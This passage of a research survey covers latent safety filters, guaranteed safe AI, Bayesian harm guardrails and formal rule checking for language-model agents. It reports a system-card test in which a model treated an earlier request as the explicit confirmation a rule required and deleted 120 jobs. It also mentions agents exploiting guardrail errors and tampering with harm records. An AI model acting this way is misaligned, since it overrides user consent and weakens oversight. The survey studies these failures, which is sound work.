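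They then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. To produce a reliably bad policy, they trained it on demonstrations with a sealed bag, where lifting from the wrong end did no harm. The arm spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those 4, it spilled a single Skittle.

However, each new constraint needs a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to using such filters with general-purpose robots and proposes a single filter that takes the constraint as a sentence in ordinary language. By comparison, adding a rule in defeasible deontic logic takes only one line.

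### When the prediction is wrong

A latent safety filter protects the robot only from what its world model can predict. The Skittles filter still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had never learned how they move.

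A model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model on driving data in which the car never entered a forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would be "teleported" to a safe place, so a safety filter built on this model would have let it drive in.

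To fix this, they train several networks to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure in its own right. The filter then steers the robot away from situations where the model's predictions are likely to be unreliable. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one. With the new filter, it also left 8% of attempts unfinished, up from 1%.

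Networks that learned from the same data can agree and all be wrong, though. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step they compare the latent that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image:

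error = ‖z − ẑ‖, where ẑ is the prediction.

The method calculates a radius q from recent prediction errors, and q grows when the errors do. The filter then uses the lowest value of V among all latents within q of the next predicted latent. On the slippery patch, the errors jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested a robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When they gave the model out-of-date images, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. The filter can only react to errors that have already happened, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety. They prove a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but as with the conformal shield, the filter's own interventions can make new runs differ from the calibration runs.

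This method would detect a freshly mopped floor in the constructed hospital, because the robot would slide further than predicted, but it would miss the thicker curtains. The model predicts that no treatment will be visible in the room, and the camera shows none, so the error is close to zero.

### When the camera cannot show the hazard

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies hidden hazards of this kind. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The robot's filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials when it had only an ordinary camera.

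Accuracy figures had hidden the problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's latents was right about overheating 87% of the time, but mostly because the wax was usually cool enough. On a measure that corrects for this, the ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise warns against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone.

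Kim and colleagues partly solved the problem by using the infrared camera only in training. They trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, and its filter lifted the pan every time. But it acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures, because the robot still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. The researchers then tightened the filter's threshold until it let through only about one in eight spills. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, this stricter camera-only filter let the robot pour in 18% of trials. A filter that also used a touch sensor let it pour in 60%.

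*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter must treat a safe and an unsafe situation alike if they have the same latent. Nothing else that reads only the latent can recover the difference either. The study compares three designs: a classifier on top of a finished world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder has an advantage when engineers replace the world model, because it doesn't depend on the old model's latent values.

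### Translating a goal into a new model

A classifier that does depend on those numbers stops working when they change. Suppose the constructed robot's old model uses its seventh number to represent someone standing at the bed, and the new model uses it for the brightness of the room. The old classifier would then report treatments in bright rooms even when no one is at the bed. Engineers can train a new classifier if they have labelled images, but it is less clear what to do when the rule refers directly to the old model's states.

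De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, posed this problem for goals. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. A goal about the agent's own sensor readings could avoid the crisis, because every model shares those readings. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings.

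He translates the goal instead. Let U be a utility function, which gives each state of the old model a value. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model to one or more states of the old, with probabilities. The new utility of a state is then the average U of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, a program also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and adjusts the two until each model can stand in for the other:

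- For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give the new model's own prediction. The same should hold the other way round.
- Corresponding states should lead to the same sensor readings.

The program measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and minimizes the total.

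In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map found in ten runs of the program. The last column, added for this report, applies the same map to an invented rule that forbids the third square of the old corridor.

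| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal carries over intact because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only when both models have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, so it would not cover a robot that got a new camera along with its new world model. It also takes too much computation for large models.

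### Translating a prohibition

The last column of the table shows why a prohibition is harder to carry over to a new model. A planner can use a utility of 0.5, but the agent either may or may not stand on the third new square. Further observation couldn't resolve the 0.5, because the agent can know exactly where it is and still not know whether the rule covers that square. The cautious choice is to forbid the square, which turns one forbidden square into two. Neither model includes the reason the old square was off limits. Someone who remembers it, perhaps that a patient's door opened onto the square, could settle whether the rule covers the new one.

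The method also cannot mark a state as new, because each state in the new model must map to old states with probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose the hospital's old model had one state for "patient alone", and the new one has a separate state for a patient doing exercises with a physiotherapist over a video link. The nearest old state is "patient alone", in which the old rule allowed the robot to disturb the patient. The translated rule therefore allows the robot to interrupt the treatment, even though the new model distinguishes it from the patient being alone.

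For the constructed hospital, it is therefore safer to keep the meaning of "treatment" outside any model, as a written definition and a fixed collection of labelled recordings. After each update, engineers train the new classifier and compare its outputs with the old one's, image by image. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because two classifiers that each miss 50 of the same 1,000 treatments have identical scores even if they miss entirely different ones and so disagree on 100 images. Ward staff can look at those 100 images and add recordings of anything the old collection lacked, such as video treatments.

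Engineers should also test predicted situations. They can give the model the start of a recording, let it predict the rest, and compare the classifier's output for the prediction with what happened. Kim and colleagues used a similar test, over 16 steps, to find what their models could not predict.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees of safety, because tests alone can't rule out failures in new conditions. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

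- A **world model** m gives, for each state and action, one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- A **safety specification** gives each pair of a policy π and a world model m a value between 0 and 1.
- A **verifier** computes or estimates that value, ideally with a proof that others can check.

For R1, the value might be the probability that the robot disturbs no patient in a year. The specification must have a value for every world model, so someone must determine what counts as a treatment, and as disturbing a treatment, in each model. The formal definition leaves this work implicit in the specification.

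The paper's appendix defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. To apply this definition, a model must include the default and the outcomes of alternative events. Suppose the robot interrupts a nurse who is changing a dressing. If the default is an undisturbed dressing change, the robot has caused harm. But if the modeller has noticed that colleagues interrupt most dressing changes and uses an interrupted one as the default, the same interruption is harmless. Because the default is part of the model, a new model can change what the specification forbids even if nobody edits the specification.

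Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed borderline cases. They warn that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it. One option they list is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to supply the concepts that are hard to define. R1 with a learned detector is such a specification, and it has its detector's weaknesses, including any reasoning shortcuts.

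### A bound on harm when the right theory is unknown

The safety of an action may depend on which world model is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that considers many models, which they call theories, and trusts the most cautious of the plausible ones. It works as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule as data arrives.
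2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it.
3. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains. Block the action if this exceeds a limit.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

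P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) among the remaining theories τ.

A constructed example shows the effect of α. Three theories of the ward start with equal priors, and after some observation they stand as follows:

| Theory | Probability now | Chance that entering disturbs a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains rarely matter | 90% | 1% |
| Curtains sometimes matter | 8% | 1.5% |
| Curtains usually hide treatments | 2% | 40% |

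If α is 0.05, the third theory is excluded because its 2% share is below 5%. The bound is then 1.5%, and the robot may enter. But each prior is one third, so δ has to be above 0.15, and the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 85%. To raise that probability to 95%, α must be below 0.0167. The third theory is then kept, the bound rises to 40%, and the robot waits. With 1,000 equally likely theories instead of three, α would have to be below 0.00005, so very improbable theories could keep the robot out.

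The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the program can calculate the probabilities exactly. It doesn't require conditions to stay the same, which looks like an answer to the problem of changing conditions. But each theory describes the whole course of events, so the bound covers new curtains only if the true theory on the list already includes their arrival. (Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for unchanging conditions. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.)

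In a test on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high, the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was low and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions when α was high. At values in between, it did about as well as simply averaging over the theories.

Each theory also has to supply a probability of harm, and the data may not show which theory defines harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so observation can't favour either. If the records start to miss cases, the evidence supports the theory about records, which is the wrong one for safety. For small α, both theories probably stay on the list until the records first fail. If the theory about when harm occurs counts tampering with the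 records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

The same would happen with the open question of whether feeding a patient is treatment. No camera image is evidence for one of two theories that differ only in their answer, so their relative probabilities never change. If both stay on the list, the guardrail follows the stricter one and keeps the robot out at mealtimes until the ward decides. That seems the right default for an unclear prohibition, but if a word had many unclear cases, the robot could enter very few rooms.

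### Whether such guarantees are achievable

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can account for its own unreliability. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee weakens over long runs, as the conformal shield's limit does.

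They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is good when people can read the model, but much weaker for a learned latent, whose assumptions are hidden in the network. The paper accordingly ranks black-box simulators near the bottom of its scale of world models.

A bolder reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true of prediction, but the specification needs a model in which people can identify harm. A system could predict what happens on a hospital ward very well without containing anything that corresponds to the ward's definition of treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help here too, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different verdicts,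 but people would still have to choose between the specifications.

Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles to their guardrail. Nobody yet knows how to limit its overcaution or calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories. If a neural network estimates the probabilities, an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

In 2026 the full programme is still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a "vision" of learned world models that people can formally verify, and the evidence it cites is a set of separate advances, such as ways to measure how much a simplified model leaves out. AI systems have become far better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier but not with defining harm.

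Dalrymple and colleagues expect narrower guarantees to come sooner, such as hardware that provably works only within a permitted area. In the hospital example, lighting the "treatment" sign on a door could remove that room from the robot's permitted area. The proof would then depend on a switch and a lock on the robot's motors, so changing the world model could not affect it.

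## Writing rules for language-model agents that act through software

A switch that lights a "treatment" sign turns a judgement about a camera image into a recorded fact. For a language-model agent, many facts are already recorded. The agent reads instructions in ordinary language and acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or delete a file. Each call names a tool and lists its arguments, so a program can read what the agent is about to do before it happens.

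Suppose the constructed hospital also has an office agent of this kind, with three rules:

- A1: it must not send a confidential record to an outside address.
- A2: it must not delete a file unless the user has consented.
- A3: if it sends a record outside, it must log the transfer the same day.

The agent proposes to email the file "ward7.pdf" to an address at another organisation. A program can check that the address is external by comparing its domain with the hospital's, without relying on a detector that sometimes misses cases. But nothing in the tool call shows whether the file is confidential.

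### What a tool call leaves out

When a tool call doesn't include a fact that a rule depends on, another tool can sometimes supply it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The call shows that the assistant is turning on the air conditioning, and a second tool reads how far each window is open.

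In other cases, the fact exists but the agent can't see it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes violations in which an authorised user makes an ordinary request and the agent doesn't know that a document is for the personnel department only, or that a client's contract has expired. The hospital can avoid these violations if its records carry labels that a program can look up, but somebody has to label every record.

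Consent is harder because the evidence for it is a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test session in which the model received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The user had asked it to "clean up the batch" in the previous turn. The model decided that this request counted as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. The user had arguably consented in the everyday sense, but the reminder was a constitutive norm that defined what counts as confirmation, and the model replaced it with a looser one. A program that checked for a new message from the user would have blocked the deletion.

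Many designs therefore divide the work between formal checks and a language model. *Sapien* (2026) formally checks the order and arguments of calls and leaves "semantic predicates" to a separate language model. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies a policy's code, but a language model fills in the facts that the code uses. Both designs rely on a learned detector again, this time for text, so a proof about the policy has the same gap as the proof about R1.

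Checking calls one at a time also misses violations that build up gradually. In an insurance example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a person must review certain applications before the company accepts them. Several agents summarise the file in turn, and each summary is faithful to the one before. The file that reaches the reviewer supports a different decision from the original application.

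### AgenticRei and the duties that follow from permitted acts

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which checks an agent's calls against explicit deontic rules. Its rule language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that release an agent from an obligation. A rule writer can attach an obligation to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of information security. A3 has this form, whereas a contrary-to-duty rule such as R2 applies after a forbidden act.

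The system handles each call in three steps:

1. A component intercepts the call and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. A logic engine outside the language model compares this with the rules. It permits or prohibits the call, and it denies the call by default if no rule applies or something goes wrong.
3. The software carries out the call or blocks it. If the call brings a duty, the software records the duty with a deadline, adds a reminder to the result that the agent receives, and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline.

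When a permission and a prohibition conflict, a separate priority statement determines which one applies, much like r3 > r1 in defeasible logic. The engine also reasons about categories, so if a rule forbids reading protected health information and someone later classifies genetic test results as such information, the rule covers them without being edited. It would not cover a diagnosis that a doctor typed into an email unless something first labelled the email.

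In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the logic took less than one. Speed is therefore no obstacle to checking every call. The prototype only simulates checking digital credentials.

Joshi and colleagues argue that four things are "structurally inexpressible" in ordinary access-control languages, which can only allow or deny: duties that follow from permitted acts, explicit priorities between rules, reasoning about categories, and trust that depends on who issued a credential. Their payments example uses all four. An agent must not make high-value payments on its own but may make them with a credential from the treasury office. A permitted payment above a reporting threshold creates a duty to file a report within 15 days, unless the customer is exempt.

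The claim is right about duties but overstated about the other rules, which an ordinary policy language can express. "Refuse a high-value payment unless the treasury office has issued an approval" gives the same verdicts as the prohibition, the permission and the priority between them. However, it doesn't show an auditor which rule overrode which, and anyone who adds another exception has to edit the condition. An allow-or-deny engine can't fully enforce the duty to report. It could refuse the next payment until the agent has filed the report, but this wouldn't affect an agent that makes no further payments.

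The printed policy also differs from its description in four ways:

- It contains no amounts. The component that intercepts the call labels a payment "high-value", so someone could raise the limit there without touching the policy. The example is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of unnoticed change.
- Its only permission requires treasury approval, and it denies whatever it doesn't permit. By itself, it would therefore block small payments too.
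- The duty to report applies to every approved payment, however small.
- The 15 days appear only in a comment for human readers.

This policy is a short illustration, and other policies could fill these gaps. But specialists wrote it, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong because its rules don't contradict each other.

### How well language models translate rules

Writing formal rules by hand is also slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, mention an estimate that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. They had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic and graded each translation on six questions, including whether it was complete, confused obligations with permissions, and had the right conditions. They call the agreement with experts'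 versions promising.

One example shows how a translation can fail even if every rule in it is correct. The code forbids a company from closing a customer's complaint except in four cases. A model translated the four exceptions as permissions but left out the prohibition. Without the prohibition, closing a complaint is always weakly permitted, so the four permissions make no difference.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests checking that each written requirement has at least one formal rule representing it. The incomplete complaint rules might pass this check, since four rules represent that clause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the written and formal versions must agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. But where the written rule has open texture, it gives no definite decision for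 the formal rule to match.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often translated rules can't work at all. They used an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters to translate the customer-service policies of an airline and a retailer. The policies come from τ²-bench, which tests whether agents follow a written policy while using tools that read or change a database (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. For instance, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user, until the user was authenticated. A much stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidates still relied on arguments that the tool didn't have.

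A simple program can find these defects by comparing the rules with the list of tools. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions to find rules that work but block the wrong things. One rule would have refused 95.9% of calls to one tool in sessions where the agent had completed its task. This test needs no formal statement of what the policy's author meant, but it catches only rules that are too strict.

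Some written rules can't become rules for an agent because they apply to somebody else. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked three language models whether an AI assistant could comply with or break each one in a single response or tool call. The answer was yes for 68% of the obligations in AI companies' specifications but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules, which mostly bind firms. A hospital that wants its agent to follow a regulation must first work out what the agent has to do for the hospital to comply.

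### How well they reason about rules

An engineer can ask a language model to apply a policy to each case instead of translating the policy once. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on 6,232 tasks covering US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task supplies the rules and the facts. The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, to compute the answer.

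The table shows scores on selected hard tasks. The first number is for direct answers and the second is for Prolog programs, which the models wrote after seeing worked examples. Baggage scores are the percentage of correct fees. The other two columns use macro F1, where random yes-or-no guessing scores roughly 50.

| Model | Baggage fees | Housing law | Claims about tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38 / 91 | 21 / 43 | 60 / 30 |
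| GPT-5.1 | 28 / 52 | 18 / 47 | 54 / 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 / 78 | 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 / 86 | 32 / 43 | 70 / 29 |

Translation helped a lot with baggage fees and hurt most models on tax claims. The scores below 50 suggest that the selection favoured questions that mislead models, so the scores are a poor guide to typical cases. The tax column covers only 30 tasks. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

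The types of error may be more lasting. Dou and colleagues examined the Prolog programs for tasks that the three OpenAI reasoning models always failed. Over 90% of the housing errors came from applying the wrong rule. In calculations of tax owed, the most common error was encoding facts, such as a person's filing status, incorrectly. This is the same kind of failure as a wrong label from a detector, although here the facts were given in the question.

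*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on single steps of deontic logic. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged 84% of the steps correctly without examples and 97% with one example of each pattern. The models tended to accept the step from "you may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance". They also accepted the step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan". A model that combined these two steps could derive permission for anything from a single permission, as in the free choice paradox, even though each step seems harmless on its own.

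Given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o also refused to infer that they "can choose to" do so. The benchmark counts this as an error because whatever is obligatory is permitted. But "can choose to" suggests that an act is optional, which an obligatory act is not, so the model's answer is defensible. Ozeki and colleagues trace many of these errors to how the question expresses permission.

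### Leaving the rules in ordinary language

The simplest alternative is to write the policy in the agent's instructions and let the model interpret it. Yu and colleagues compared this with a gate, a program that checks each call against the translated rules. For an agent running on the 26-billion-parameter model, the table shows what share of database-changing calls broke the policy.

| Policy | In the instructions only | With the gate |
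|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retailer | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

In the airline test, the agent also made far fewer such calls with the gate, but it completed tasks more consistently. A frontier model would probably break fewer rules without a gate. The first figure also falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer counts as consent to several changes.

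A developer can also train a model on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and has final authority over the company's other guidance for the model, but that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

Rhodes and Singer measured how well models comply with such documents. They wrote four test prompts for each rule and had another language model judge the answers. On rules that each model's developer states as strict requirements, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none in 88 tests, a Claude Sonnet model broke 3 in 87, and GPT-4o broke 58 in 160. GPT-4o is more than a year older than the version of OpenAI's document in the test, but its age explains only part of this result. On a smaller set of the same tests, GPT-4o failed 41.5% and GPT-5.5, which was released after the document, failed 31.7%.

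These rates depend on the judge. When three models judged the same sample, GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Extracting rules also tended to drop qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are. In Anthropic's audit, one model probed Claude Opus 5 in about 3,200 sessions and another graded it. Opus 5 did particularly well on adherence to the constitution, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

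People also find it hard to judge compliance with a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed on whether an agent had complied only 65% to 74% of the time, and that none of the automated evaluators did better than one that always answered "compliant". It recommends turning each clause into a predicate that a program can check against the record of events, and marking separately the parts that remain open to interpretation.

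For the hospital's office agent, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | A program checks each call | The model interprets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Follows the wording or a default, even when that defeats the purpose | Can take the purpose into account, but may get it wrong |
| Audit | The log can show which rule applied and on what facts | Somebody has to judge each conversation |
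| Dependence on the model | Only for predicates that need judgement, and for any translation by a model | Complete |

Suppose another hospital urgently needs an unconscious patient's allergy record. A program that enforces A1 blocks the email because nobody wrote an exception. A model free to interpret the rule by its purpose might send it, but it could also treat yesterday's request as consent today. The agent's hospital could have the program block the email and let the agent flag a possible exception for a doctor to approve.

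The program's check on addresses still works after the model is replaced, because a new model doesn't change which addresses are outside the hospital. But if the model decides which records are confidential, the hospital has to retest the model after every update, just as it retests the robot's treatment classifier.
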